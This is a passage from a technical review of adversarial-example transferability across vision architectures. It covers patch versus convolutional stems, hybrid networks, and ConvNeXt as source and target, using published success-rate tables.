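According to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), a sticker made for one patch of a ViT remains highly effective when moved to another patch, but it can lose much of its effect when it no longer lines up with the grid. The embedding equation explains why. A shift by a whole number of patches gives $E$ the same values at a different position, whereas a smaller shift splits the sticker differently and gives $E$ different inputs. Exact alignment is therefore a requirement for stickers that an attacker makes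 on the grid and then moves. It isn't a general rule, because Croce and Hein had no trouble making stickers for positions off the grid. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) puts it too strongly when it describes alignment as a strict requirement of earlier stickers for ViTs that makes them impractical in the real world.

A ViT's perturbations can therefore depend on the exact position of its patches, but it is less clear how much this matters for transfer to another network. Ordinary transfer tests don't shift the image, so the patch grids of ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 coincide. Stickers can't be used to measure the effect directly either, because *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* also found that they don't transfer to other models. A simple check would be to make ordinary adversarial examples on ViT-B/16 and shift them by eight pixels before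 giving them to the targets. If patch alignment matters, the attack success rate should fall more on Mixer-B/16 than on ResNet-50.

There is also some evidence that splitting the image into patches doesn't limit transfer much. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced PatchOut, which changes only some of the patches at each step of an attack on a ViT. Its updates follow the patch grid even more closely than ordinary ones, which should reduce transfer if the grid is the obstacle. The paper reports that PatchOut increases transfer, and credits this to less overfitting and more varied perturbations. The reduced overfitting could be hiding a smaller loss of transfer caused by the grid. But the paper also combined PatchOut with its other attack, PNA, which ignores how attention weights respond to the image, and the combination transferred well to convolutional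 networks. The paper concludes that transformers and convolutional networks differ less than one might suspect.

### Replacing the stem of a ConvNeXt

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to replace one network's patch embedding with overlapping convolutions. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) built such networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* to study adversarial training. For the smallest ConvNeXt, they replaced the 4×4 patches with two stride-2 3×3 convolutions, and for ConvNeXt-B they added a third convolution. The grid that reaches the first block stays the same size, but neighbouring windows now overlap.

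Zheng and colleagues later included ConvNeXts with both stems among their targets, all of them adversarially trained. Their own attack, the strongest in the comparison, combines many versions of five source networks. The table shows success rates at 16/255. The only sources in the last two rows are an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, neither of which has a patch embedding.

| Attack | Target | Patch stem (%) | Convolutional stem (%) |
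| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM, five sources | ConvNeXt-L | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| MI-FGSM, five sources | ConvNeXt-B | 23.3 | 25.2 |
| Strongest attack, five sources | ConvNeXt-L | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Strongest attack, five sources | ConvNeXt-B | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Strongest attack, ResNet-50 sources | ConvNeXt-L | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| Strongest attack, ResNet-50 sources | ConvNeXt-B | 54.6 | 53.2 |

The stem makes almost no difference. In Zheng and colleagues' twenty attacks from the five sources at this budget, the stems never differ by more than 1.9 points. For most attacks, the patch version is slightly easier to fool for ConvNeXt-L and slightly harder for ConvNeXt-B. With 1,000 images, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The rates probably include images that the networks misclassify even without an attack, but these errors can't hide much of a difference, since the weakest attacks at 4/255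 score only about 10% on all four networks. The ResNet-50 rows matter most for the hypothesis, which predicts that a patch stem gives some protection against sources without patches. They show no sign of such protection.

Different groups trained the two versions, so the swap is imperfect. Singh and colleagues compare their ConvNeXt-B with a patch-stem version that is probably the one Zheng and colleagues attacked. The patch-stem version had 300 epochs of adversarial training, and the convolutional-stem version had 250. Under direct attack at 4/255 they are about equally robust, classifying 55.8% and 56.1% of images correctly. The difference in training could still have offset an effect of the stem on transfer, but only if it did so for both sizes of network.

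A more serious limitation is that the patches are only 4 pixels wide and the networks are adversarially trained. Croce and Hein found that aligned stickers lost their advantage on DeiT-S after adversarial training. If the same holds for perturbations of the whole image, these ConvNeXts are unlikely to show an effect of the grid. The comparison is good evidence that small patches don't protect an adversarially trained target, but weak evidence about the 16×16 patches of an ordinary ViT.

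### What stem swaps do under direct attack

Singh and colleagues also replaced the stems of networks with 16×16 patches, using convolutional stems and nearly the same training recipe. The convolutional stems had no pretrained weights, so those networks needed an extra round of ordinary training before adversarial training. They measured only direct attacks, but the results show which perturbations a stem might change robustness to. Each entry is the percentage of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The $\ell_\infty$ attack has the usual limit on the change to each pixel, here 4/255. The $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of its absolute changes, so both can change a few pixels a lot. None of the networks had trained against the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attacks.

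| Network | Stem | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 patches | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutions | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 16×16 patches | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutions | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | 16×16 patches | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutions | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

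Under the usual pixel limit, the convolutional stem adds one point for ConvNeXt-T and four for ViT-S. Under the other two limits, it adds between 10 and 13 points for every network. Nearly all transfer studies use the pixel limit, so they could miss an effect of the stem that would appear under an $\ell_2$ limit. The effect also depends on network size. For ConvNeXt-B, after 50 epochs with either stem, the difference is 0.04 points under the pixel limit and 1.5 points under $\ell_2$, so it is not surprising that Zheng and colleagues found no difference for that network.

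Patches can sometimes improve robustness. Croce and Hein replaced the single wide convolution and pooling layer in ResNet-50's stem with patches and kept the training fixed. Accuracy under the pixel limit hardly changed (28.1% before and 27.4% after), but under $\ell_2$ it rose from 16.7% to 35.4%. ConvNeXt-T, however, became more robust when a stack of small convolutions replaced its patches. Window overlap can't fully explain these results, since the worst and best of these stems both have overlapping windows.

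ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S are the most useful networks in the table for separating the effect of patches from that of attention. Both turn the image into the same grid of tokens and keep the grid's size constant, but ViT-S mixes the tokens with attention and the ConvNeXt with depthwise convolution. Each can have a patch stem or a convolutional stem, which gives four networks in which the stem and the token mixer vary independently. Singh and colleagues released the adversarially trained versions, and they had to train ordinary versions with convolutional stems as starting points. If patch embedding limits transfer, adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 should fool both networks with convolutional stems more often than both networks with patch stems. If attention limits it, they should fool both ConvNeXts more often than both ViTs, whichever stem they have.

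## Networks that combine convolution and attention

In most published results, a ResNet's adversarial examples fool hybrids that begin with convolutions more often than they fool a ViT, but less often than they fool another ResNet. This would be expected if networks share weaknesses because they move information across the image in the same way. But the rates for Swin, which mixes tokens only by attention, also fall in this range, so convolution may not explain the hybrids' rates.

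### Where the convolution sits

The simplest hybrid, ViT-B/16-Res from the original ViT paper, puts its convolutions before the transformer. CoAtNet, Visformer and LeViT use convolution early in a pyramid and attention later. CoAtNet has two convolution stages followed by two attention stages, and Visformer has one followed by two. LeViT shrinks the image to a 14×14 grid with four 3×3 convolutions before its first attention layer.

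ConViT builds something like convolution into the attention itself. In most of its layers, each head blends ordinary attention with a second set of weights $P$:

$$A = (1-g)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + g\,P$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ depends only on the position of token $j$ relative to token $i$, and each head learns its own gate $g$, between 0 and 1. At the start of training, each head's $P$ favours one nearby position, so the heads together act like a small convolution kernel. Training can keep this behaviour or remove it. ConViT has no convolution layer after its patch embedding, so strictly it is a transformer initialised to act like a convolution.

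Researchers disagree about which networks count as hybrids. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) includes Swin and T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring tokens in several steps before its main transformer. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) includes T2T-ViT and TNT, which runs a small transformer inside each patch. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) also accepts networks that combine the two designs only during training, so it includes DeiT, one version of which learns from a convolutional teacher. Yet none of these four networks has convolution layers in its main blocks.

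Attack papers often do the opposite and list networks with convolution layers as ViTs. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) does this with LeViT and Visformer, and reserves "hybrid" for MobileViTv2, which it tests alongside the convolutional targets. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) counts even MaxViT as a ViT, although every MaxViT block contains convolutions. The four transformer targets in the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues are ViT, Swin, Visformer and PiT. PiT is a borderline case. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes it as a ViT with pooling layers between its stages, but those layers are strided depthwise convolutions. By contrast, *NAT* (2025) classes 18 of its 41 targets as hybrids, 16 as convolutional networks and 7 as transformers. An average over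 "ViTs" or "hybrids" can therefore cover very different networks in different papers, so rates for individual networks are more useful.

### The 2021 transfer tests

Aldahdooh and colleagues used ten networks as both sources and targets: three plain ViTs, ViT-Res-16 (their name for ViT-B/16-Res), two T2T-ViTs, TNT-S, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16. All ten correctly classify the clean versions of the 1,000 test images. FGSM examples transferred best within a family and poorly between families, and transfer within a family fell as the networks grew larger.

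Aldahdooh and colleagues also used Square and RayS, which query the source without using its gradients. With these attacks, examples from plain ViTs and hybrids fooled the convolutional networks much more often than the reverse. In their summary, they write that examples from convolutional networks don't transfer to transformers, but in the results section they report only that these examples transfer much less. The asymmetry also appears with gradient attacks, for example between ViT-B and ResNet-50 in the table by Benz and colleagues.

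Part of the asymmetry could come from perturbation size. RayS searches for the smallest change that fools the source model, and on the hybrids it needed larger, visible changes. These examples may fool a ResNet simply because they alter the image more. This explanation doesn't apply to Square, which uses the full perturbation budget from its first step.

The plain ViTs also don't seem to be more robust in general. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a fixed remixing of the colour channels, which doesn't depend on any source network. It fooled the plain ViTs on 12.5% to 22.6% of images, ResNet-50 on 11.9%, and the four hybrids on only 5.4% to 10.1%. However, a colour shift is very different from a faint adversarial pattern.

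In the same paper, Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested how well PGD perturbations survive image processing. They attacked each network at 4/255 and then compressed the images as JPEGs. ViT-B/16 still misclassified 90.2% of them, the hybrid ViT-Res-16 57.5% and ResNet-50 27.9%, which puts the hybrid about halfway between the other two. When they used a 3×3 median filter instead, the error rates were 97.2%, 96.7% and 61.4%, so the hybrid behaved like the ViT. ViT-Res-16 takes larger images than the other networks (384 pixels wide), which may help its perturbations survive such a small filter.

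Shao and colleagues built a similar grid using only FGSM, with budgets up to 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale (25.5/255). Plain ViTs were the strongest sources and convolutional networks were the easiest targets. Examples from convolutional networks rarely fooled the ViTs. The hybrids were therefore weaker sources than plain ViTs and harder targets than convolutional networks, which fits a position between the two.

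FGSM is a poor test of T2T-ViTs as source models. Shao and colleagues note that T2T modules make a network more resistant to this one-step attack, even when the attacker has full access. Under AutoAttack, the same networks are much easier to fool than plain ViTs. Low transfer rates in a T2T-ViT row may therefore mean only that FGSM failed on the source.

The same paper also uses direct attacks for a closer comparison of a hybrid with the architectures it combines. ViT-B/16-Res has the same number and width of transformer layers as ViT-B/16, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the two attacks each have a budget of 0.001 (about 0.26/255).

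| Network | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |

Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/16 keeps about 53% of its clean accuracy, ViT-B/16-Res 33% and the ResNet 17%. The hybrid is again close to the midpoint. But Swin-S, which has no convolution in its blocks, keeps only 10%, less than the ResNet. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that modules that help a transformer learn fine local patterns make it less robust, and they also test this with frequency-filtered attacks. They add that a larger share of transformer blocks makes a mixed network more robust, since T2T-ViT-24 does better than T2T-ViT-14. However, T2T-ViT-24 is also wider and has 64 million weights, compared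 with 22 million.

### Source and target scores from 2023

Li, Domico and colleagues tried to rank plain transformers, hybrids and convolutional networks directly. They took six ImageNet-trained networks (a ViT, DeiT, ConViT, Swin, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) and trained a new final classifier for each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, keeping the other weights fixed. They ran ten-step PGD at 4/255 on the images that all six classified correctly, which numbered between 4,542 and 7,517 per dataset. At 8/255, many transfer rates reached 100%.

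If $T(s,t)$ is the transfer rate from source $s$ to target $t$, the scores of a network $m$ are

$$\text{source score}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{t\neq m} T(m,t)^2},\qquad \text{target score}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{s\neq m} T(s,m)^2}$$

A high target score means that the network is easy to fool. The normalized scores for CIFAR-100 were:

| Networks | Source score | Target score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
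| DeiT, ConViT and Swin (average) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 (average) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The hybrids fall between the other two groups on both scores. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10 but much weaker on STL-10. Li, Domico and colleagues conclude that hybrids don't combine the advantages of convolutional networks and transformers, and they recommend plain transformers for both attack and defence.

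The result is weak evidence about convolution, because none of the three "hybrids" has a convolution layer after its patch embedding. DeiT has the same architecture as the ViT, and it may not have had a convolutional teacher either. Li, Domico and colleagues list both models at 86.6 million weights, but the version of DeiT that learns from a teacher needs a second classifier, which adds about 0.8 million. If DeiT had no such teacher, any difference between it and the ViT comes from ordinary training choices.

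The choice of networks also raises the ViT's source score, because three of its five targets are other transformers, while each ResNet has only one similar network to attack. The same imbalance should make the ResNets look hard to fool, since four of their five attackers are transformers. They are still the easiest targets, so the target ranking is better supported than the source ranking.

### LeViT and ConViT as targets

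LeViT and ConViT use convolution, or an imitation of it, in different parts of the network. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* tested both under the same protocol, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, ten steps for the iterated attacks, and images that all the networks classify correctly. The rates below are percentages averaged over the same four source models: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and CaiT-S, a deeper plain transformer. The last row averages the rates for two Inception networks, an Inception-ResNet and a ResNet-152.

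| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConViT-B | 25.6 | 35.3 | 58.3 |
| DeiT-B | 22.1 | 33.5 | 56.0 |
| LeViT-256 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 43.8 |
| Convolutional networks | 18.8 | 14.2 | 35.6 |

ConViT behaves like a plain transformer, with rates slightly higher than DeiT-B's but within four points of them. LeViT's rates are between those of DeiT-B and the convolutional networks under both iterated attacks, and somewhat closer to those of the convolutional networks. FGSM doesn't separate LeViT from the convolutional networks, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the single-step grids from 2021.

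LeViT's training could contribute to this, since its designers used a convolutional network as a teacher. A target's overall vulnerability is also hard to separate from its similarity to the sources. A newer table in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) helps with this by comparing attacks that combine the gradients of several source networks. Two of its baselines, SVRE and CWA, suit different targets. If a target is just vulnerable overall, both attacks should do well on it. The ratio of their success rates therefore removes most of the effect of overall vulnerability and leaves the target's response to the change of attack.

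| Target | SVRE (%) | CWA (%) | CWA ÷ SVRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-B | 23.2 | 49.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B | 13.1 | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| ConViT-B | 23.9 | 48.8 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| LeViT | 19.3 | 21.1 | 1.1 |
| PiT-B | 11.5 | 10.6 | 0.9 |
| Visformer | 19.2 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| VGG-16 | 42.1 | 34.3 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.0 | 12.9 | 0.4 |

Changing from SVRE to CWA roughly doubles the rates on ViT-B, DeiT-B and ConViT-B. It lowers the rates on every convolutional network, not counting VGG-19, whose printed SVRE rate doesn't match the average for its row. The rates on LeViT and Visformer hardly change. Those on CaiT-S and TNT-S, which have a constant grid like ViT-B, rise by factors of 1.9 and 1.7.

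ViT-B and DeiT-B provide a check on the method because they share an architecture but were trained differently. DeiT-B's rates are 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as ViT-B's under all five ensemble attacks in the table, but changing the attack changes both networks' rates by almost the same proportion. Training seems to have changed how easily attacks of any kind fool the network, and the ratio cancels out this difference.

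LeViT and Visformer therefore fall between plain transformers and convolutional networks in more than their average vulnerability, but so do Swin-B and PiT-B. All four use a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, whereas ViT-B, DeiT-B, ConViT-B, CaiT-S and TNT-S keep a constant grid of 16×16 patches. The grid explains the grouping at least as well as convolution does, and it also explains why ConViT's imitation of convolution makes no visible difference. Networks with early convolutions followed by a constant grid, such as the ViT-S with a convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues trained, would help to separate the two explanations.

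### Visformer and PiT in newer attack papers

Attack papers since 2025 often test ViT-B, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T together. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses all four as sources, along with ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121. Its attacks take ten steps with a budget of 16/255, and all eight networks classify the 1,000 clean images correctly. The table shows percentages for a baseline attack that combines momentum with random resizing and padding. The "Convolutional" figures average the results for the four convolutional networks, excluding attacks on the source itself.

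| Source | Convolutional | ViT-B | PiT-B | Swin-T | Visformer-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 68.2 | 30.2 | 39.3 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| ViT-B | 53.5 | – | 54.0 | 61.7 | 55.0 |
| PiT-B | 56.7 | 47.9 | – | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Swin-T | 61.6 | 48.7 | 65.3 | – | 69.3 |
| Visformer-S | 69.3 | 53.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | – |

Attacks crafted on convolutional networks fool Visformer-S at a rate slightly above the midpoint between the rates for ViT-B and the convolutional networks. The rate for Swin-T is almost the same, and the rate for PiT-B is closer to that for ViT-B. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with the momentum attack GI-FGSM at the same budget. With ResNet-50 as the source, GI-FGSM fools ViT-B/16 on 15.7% of images, PiT-B on 28.1%, Swin-T on 36.2% and Visformer-S on 38.3%. It fools four other convolutional networks on 49.2%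 to 72.0% of images.

In all 52 combinations of an attack and a convolutional source in the two papers, ViT-B is the hardest of the four models to fool and PiT-B the second hardest. Visformer-S and Swin-T are easier to fool, and their order varies. Targeted attacks succeed far less often but give a similar result. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) finds ViT-B/16 and PiT-B much harder to fool than Visformer and leaves the reason to future study.

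Still, hybrids and convolutional networks can be similarly vulnerable to transferred attacks. With VGG-16 as the source, GI-FGSM fools Visformer-S on 49.1% of images and ResNet-152 on 47.3%. The low rates on ViT-B may also be partly due to its training, as the gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B in the ensemble table suggests, so comparing Visformer-S with ViT-B alone would probably exaggerate the effect of architecture.

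In the table by Liu, Peng and colleagues, Visformer-S has the highest success rate as a source in every column where it can be compared, rather than falling between convolutional networks and transformers. Its examples fool the convolutional networks about as often as those networks fool each other, and they fool ViT-B more often than examples from PiT-B or Swin-T do. With SIM, an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales, Visformer-S is still the best source against ViT-B, PiT-B and Swin-T. Against the convolutional networks it reaches 65.8%, slightly below the 68.6% those networks reach against each other.

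This differs from the 2021 and 2023 results, where the hybrids were weaker sources than plain ViTs. Those tests used other networks, many of them without convolution layers, and attacks without momentum. Swin-T's average rate against the convolutional networks drops from 61.6% to 39.6% when SIM replaces random resizing, although Visformer-S does well with both. A ranking of sources from a single attack is therefore not very informative.

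Perhaps a perturbation that has to work through convolution and then attention is less specific to either. Network size may also matter, since Visformer-S has about 40 million weights and ViT-B has 87 million, and larger Mixers were also worse sources. But Swin-T is smaller than Visformer-S and transfers less well, so size can't be the whole explanation. Visformer's designers arrived at their network by converting DeiT-S into ResNet-50 one step at a time. Measuring transfer from and to each intermediate network, with the training recipe held fixed, would show whether transfer changes with the added convolutions or with the shrinking grid.

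## ConvNeXt as source and target

ConvNeXt mixes tokens by convolution, as ResNet-50 does, but its training recipe and most of the rest of its design resemble Swin's. It should therefore behave like other convolutional networks if the token mixer determines how well adversarial examples transfer, and like Swin if the rest of the design or the training matters more. The most detailed evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used ConvNeXts as both sources and targets. As a target, ConvNeXt is close to Swin. As a source, it does well against both convolutional networks and transformers, though part of its success against convolutional networks comes from one target that is itself a ConvNeXt.

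### Four groups of networks and the DRAP attack

Zheng and colleagues sort networks by architecture and by whether they had adversarial training. This gives four groups, with 31 targets in all.

| Group | Targets |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolutional networks (10) | AlexNet, VGG-16, DenseNet-201, GoogLeNet, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3-L, MNASNet, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt-L |
| Ordinary metaformers (7) | ViT-S, DeiT-S, PoolFormer-S, TNT-S, Swin-S, XCiT-S, CaiT-S |
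| Adversarially trained convolutional networks (10) | ResNet-50, two wide ResNets, four ConvNeXts, three Inception networks |
| Adversarially trained metaformers (4) | Swin-B, Swin-L, XCiT-L, ViT-B with a convolutional stem |

PoolFormer counts as a metaformer because of its block layout, although it has no attention.

Their attack, DRAP, looks for a perturbation that fools many varied sources and keeps working when the image changes a little more. In the notation used so far, it solves

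$$\max_{\|x^{\mathrm{adv}}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \min_{\|r_k\|_\infty\le\rho} J_k(x^{\mathrm{adv}}+r_k,\,y)$$

where $J_k$ is the loss of the $k$-th source and $r_k$ is the small change that does most to restore that source's correct answer. DRAP takes the sources one at a time. It finds $r_k$ in five small gradient steps, then makes one momentum step that raises the loss at the shifted image. For variety, each architecture contributes 40 sets of weights, which Zheng and colleagues saved after successive epochs of extra training. Five architectures therefore give 200 sources and 200 steps.

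At 4/255, DRAP fools the 31 targets on about 46% of images on average, compared with 22.2% for I-FGSM. Without the search for $r_k$, DRAP still averages 43.6%, so most of its lead must come from the varied sources and the momentum.

The five architectures in the main test are ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and XCiT-S. Because one of them is ConvNeXt-T, the test can't show how ConvNeXt-L fares against unrelated sources. Two smaller tests, each with two source architectures, are more useful for this.

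### ConvNeXt-L as a target

Both small tests used 80 steps at 4/255, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as one source. The second source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in one test and an ordinary ViT-B in the other. The table gives DRAP's success rates in percent. The last column compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures), because a success rate that is already 80% has little room to rise.

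| Target | Two ResNet-50s | ResNet-50 and ViT-B | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine other convolutional networks (average) | 75.8 | 78.3 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 17.0 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| PoolFormer-S | 48.6 | 60.1 | 1.6 |
| Swin-S | 12.5 | 19.3 | 1.7 |
| XCiT-S | 15.6 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| CaiT-S | 10.5 | 17.7 | 1.8 |
| TNT-S | 21.1 | 44.2 | 3.0 |
| ViT-S | 18.0 | 40.1 | 3.0 |
| DeiT-S | 23.5 | 55.8 | 4.1 |

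With ResNet-50 and ViT-B as sources, DRAP fools ConvNeXt-L on 26.2% of images. The average for its group of ten models is 73.1%, and the lowest rate among the other nine is 63.6%, for AlexNet. ConvNeXt-L's rate is much closer to that of Swin-S, which is 19.3%. Clean errors have little effect on this comparison, because GhostNet, a weaker attack from the two ResNet-50s, fools ConvNeXt-L on 7.3% of images and Swin-S on 5.4%, and the two models' clean error rates are unlikely to be higher than that.

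The odds show a similar pattern. Replacing the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ViT-B helps about as much against ConvNeXt-L as against Swin-S. It helps more against ViT-S, DeiT-S and TNT-S, and less against most of the convolutional networks. Chance could shift each ratio by about a fifth, so ConvNeXt-L's ratio is not clearly different from VGG-16's, the highest of the nine, but it is clearly different from those of ViT-S and DeiT-S.

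PoolFormer-S has a pyramid layout, transformer-like blocks and a recipe much like those of ConvNeXt and Swin, yet the two ResNet-50s fool it on almost half of the images. Those features alone therefore can't explain ConvNeXt-L's low rate. Swin-S has them too, and its rate is a quarter of PoolFormer-S's. ConvNeXt-L is nearly as hard to fool as Swin-S despite having no attention, so attention can't explain both low rates, though it might protect Swin-S.

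Size may explain this. ConvNeXt-L has about 198 million weights, roughly four times as many as Swin-S and at least six times as many as PoolFormer-S. It is also more accurate than both. PoolFormer's overlapping stem and fixed averaging may also make it easier to fool. A ConvNeXt of about PoolFormer's size would be a better comparison, but Zheng and colleagues used ConvNeXt-T only as a source.

### ConvNeXt and Swin after adversarial training

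The adversarially trained targets allow a closer comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin. One research group trained both in base and large sizes, so differences in size and training should be small. The table shows DRAP's success rates in percent. "Two ResNet-50s" means one ordinary and one adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Sources | Budget | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
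| Two ResNet-50s | 4/255 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| All five architectures | 4/255 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Two ResNet-50s | 16/255 | 54.6 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| All five architectures | 16/255 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

ConvNeXt is the easier target in all eight comparisons, by at most 4.6 points. Two convolutional sources fool it only slightly more often than they fool the target with attention, although a large token-mixer effect should produce a wider gap.

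This is the best evidence in the study that ConvNeXt behaves like Swin as a target. Its main weakness is that it covers only adversarially trained networks, which may differ less from one another than ordinary networks do. Clean errors also make up a large part of these rates at 4/255, since even I-FGSM from the five architectures scores about 10% on all four networks.

Including an ordinary ConvNeXt-T among the five sources gives no special advantage against the adversarially trained ConvNeXts. At 4/255, their rates rise by about two points when the attack uses five source architectures instead of two, and so do Swin-L's. ConvNeXt-T does make a very large difference against an ordinary ConvNeXt, though.

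### ConvNeXt-T as a source

Zheng and colleagues also varied the ordinary sources while keeping the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and XCiT-S in every set. The table shows DRAP's average success rate (%) on ordinary targets at 4/255, both for this test and for their tests of removing a whole group of sources. Dashes mark results that aren't in the paper.

| Ordinary sources, besides the two adversarially trained ones | Convolutional targets | Metaformer targets |
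| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 47.8 | – |
| ConvNeXt-T | 67.6 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 67.4 | 30.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B | 71.4 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | – | 35.2 |
| ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B | 80.3 | 42.6 |

ConvNeXt-T nearly matches the combination of ResNet-50 and ViT-B on both groups of targets. If each architecture contributed 40 sets of weights, as in the main test, ConvNeXt-T does this with half as many ordinary models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it shares vulnerabilities with both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and recommend it as a "two-in-one" source for attackers who can use only a few models. They call it a hybrid because its design borrows from vision transformers, though it contains no attention.

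The result for the ten convolutional targets is weaker than it looks, because one of them is ConvNeXt-L. DRAP fools ConvNeXt-L on 26.2% of images when ResNet-50 and ViT-B are the only sources, and on 77.4% when the sources cover all five architectures, including ConvNeXt-T. The second test also uses more steps and adds the adversarially trained sources, but these changes do little for the other targets. The average for the other nine convolutional networks rises from 78.3% to 80.6%, and the rate on Swin-S rises from 19.3% to 28.5%, while the rate on ViT-S falls from 40.1% to 38.8%.

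The same relationship is even clearer in targeted attacks. Using the original weights of all five architectures and a budget of 16/255, the ensemble attack SVRE makes ConvNeXt-L give the chosen wrong label on 84.4% of images. The next highest rate among the 31 targets is 29.9%, on PoolFormer-S, and the rate on Swin-S is 7.8%.

ConvNeXt-L could affect the averages enough to change how the source sets compare. In a rough calculation, if DRAP fools it on 77% of images whenever ConvNeXt-T is a source and on 26% otherwise, the nine other convolutional networks would average 66.5% with ConvNeXt-T, 72.0% with ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and 70.7% with ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B. Without ConvNeXt-L, the apparent tie would become a lead of more than five points for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T would no longer raise the average. The two assumed rates come from tests with different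 source sets, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the effect on a ten-network average is bound to be large.

ConvNeXt-T also can't fully replace an ordinary convolutional source. Adding ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B raises the average on convolutional targets by nine points, although some of that gain may come from the additional steps.

The metaformer results better support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion, since none of those targets is a ConvNeXt. Pairing ViT-B with ConvNeXt-T instead of ResNet-50 raises the metaformer average from 30.5% to 37.8%. When Zheng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with VGG-19, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121 in the set of five architectures, the average stayed between 40.8% and 42.6%, no higher than with ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T therefore helps against metaformers in a way that ordinary convolutional networks don't.

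### Could a shared training recipe explain this?

Metaformer targets are usually trained with a recipe close to ConvNeXt-T's, while ResNet-50 and ViT-B usually aren't. Attacks from ConvNeXt-T might therefore transfer well to metaformers because the models learned from the same data in the same way. The recipe might also explain why attacks from ResNet-50 rarely fool ConvNeXt-L.

PoolFormer-S is evidence against the second of these ideas, because it has a similar recipe and adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 often fool it. One way to test the first is to check which targets become easier to fool once ConvNeXt-T is among the sources. Zheng and colleagues give a full breakdown at 16/255, with 50 steps in both tests, so the number of steps can't explain the differences.

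| Target | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (%) | All five architectures (%) | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-L | 69.7 | 98.7 | 33 |
| PoolFormer-S | 91.0 | 98.1 | 5.1 |
| XCiT-S | 41.2 | 77.6 | 4.9 |
| TNT-S | 82.8 | 95.5 | 4.4 |
| Swin-S | 56.8 | 84.8 | 4.2 |
| CaiT-S | 44.7 | 76.6 | 4.0 |
| ViT-S | 84.4 | 94.8 | 3.4 |
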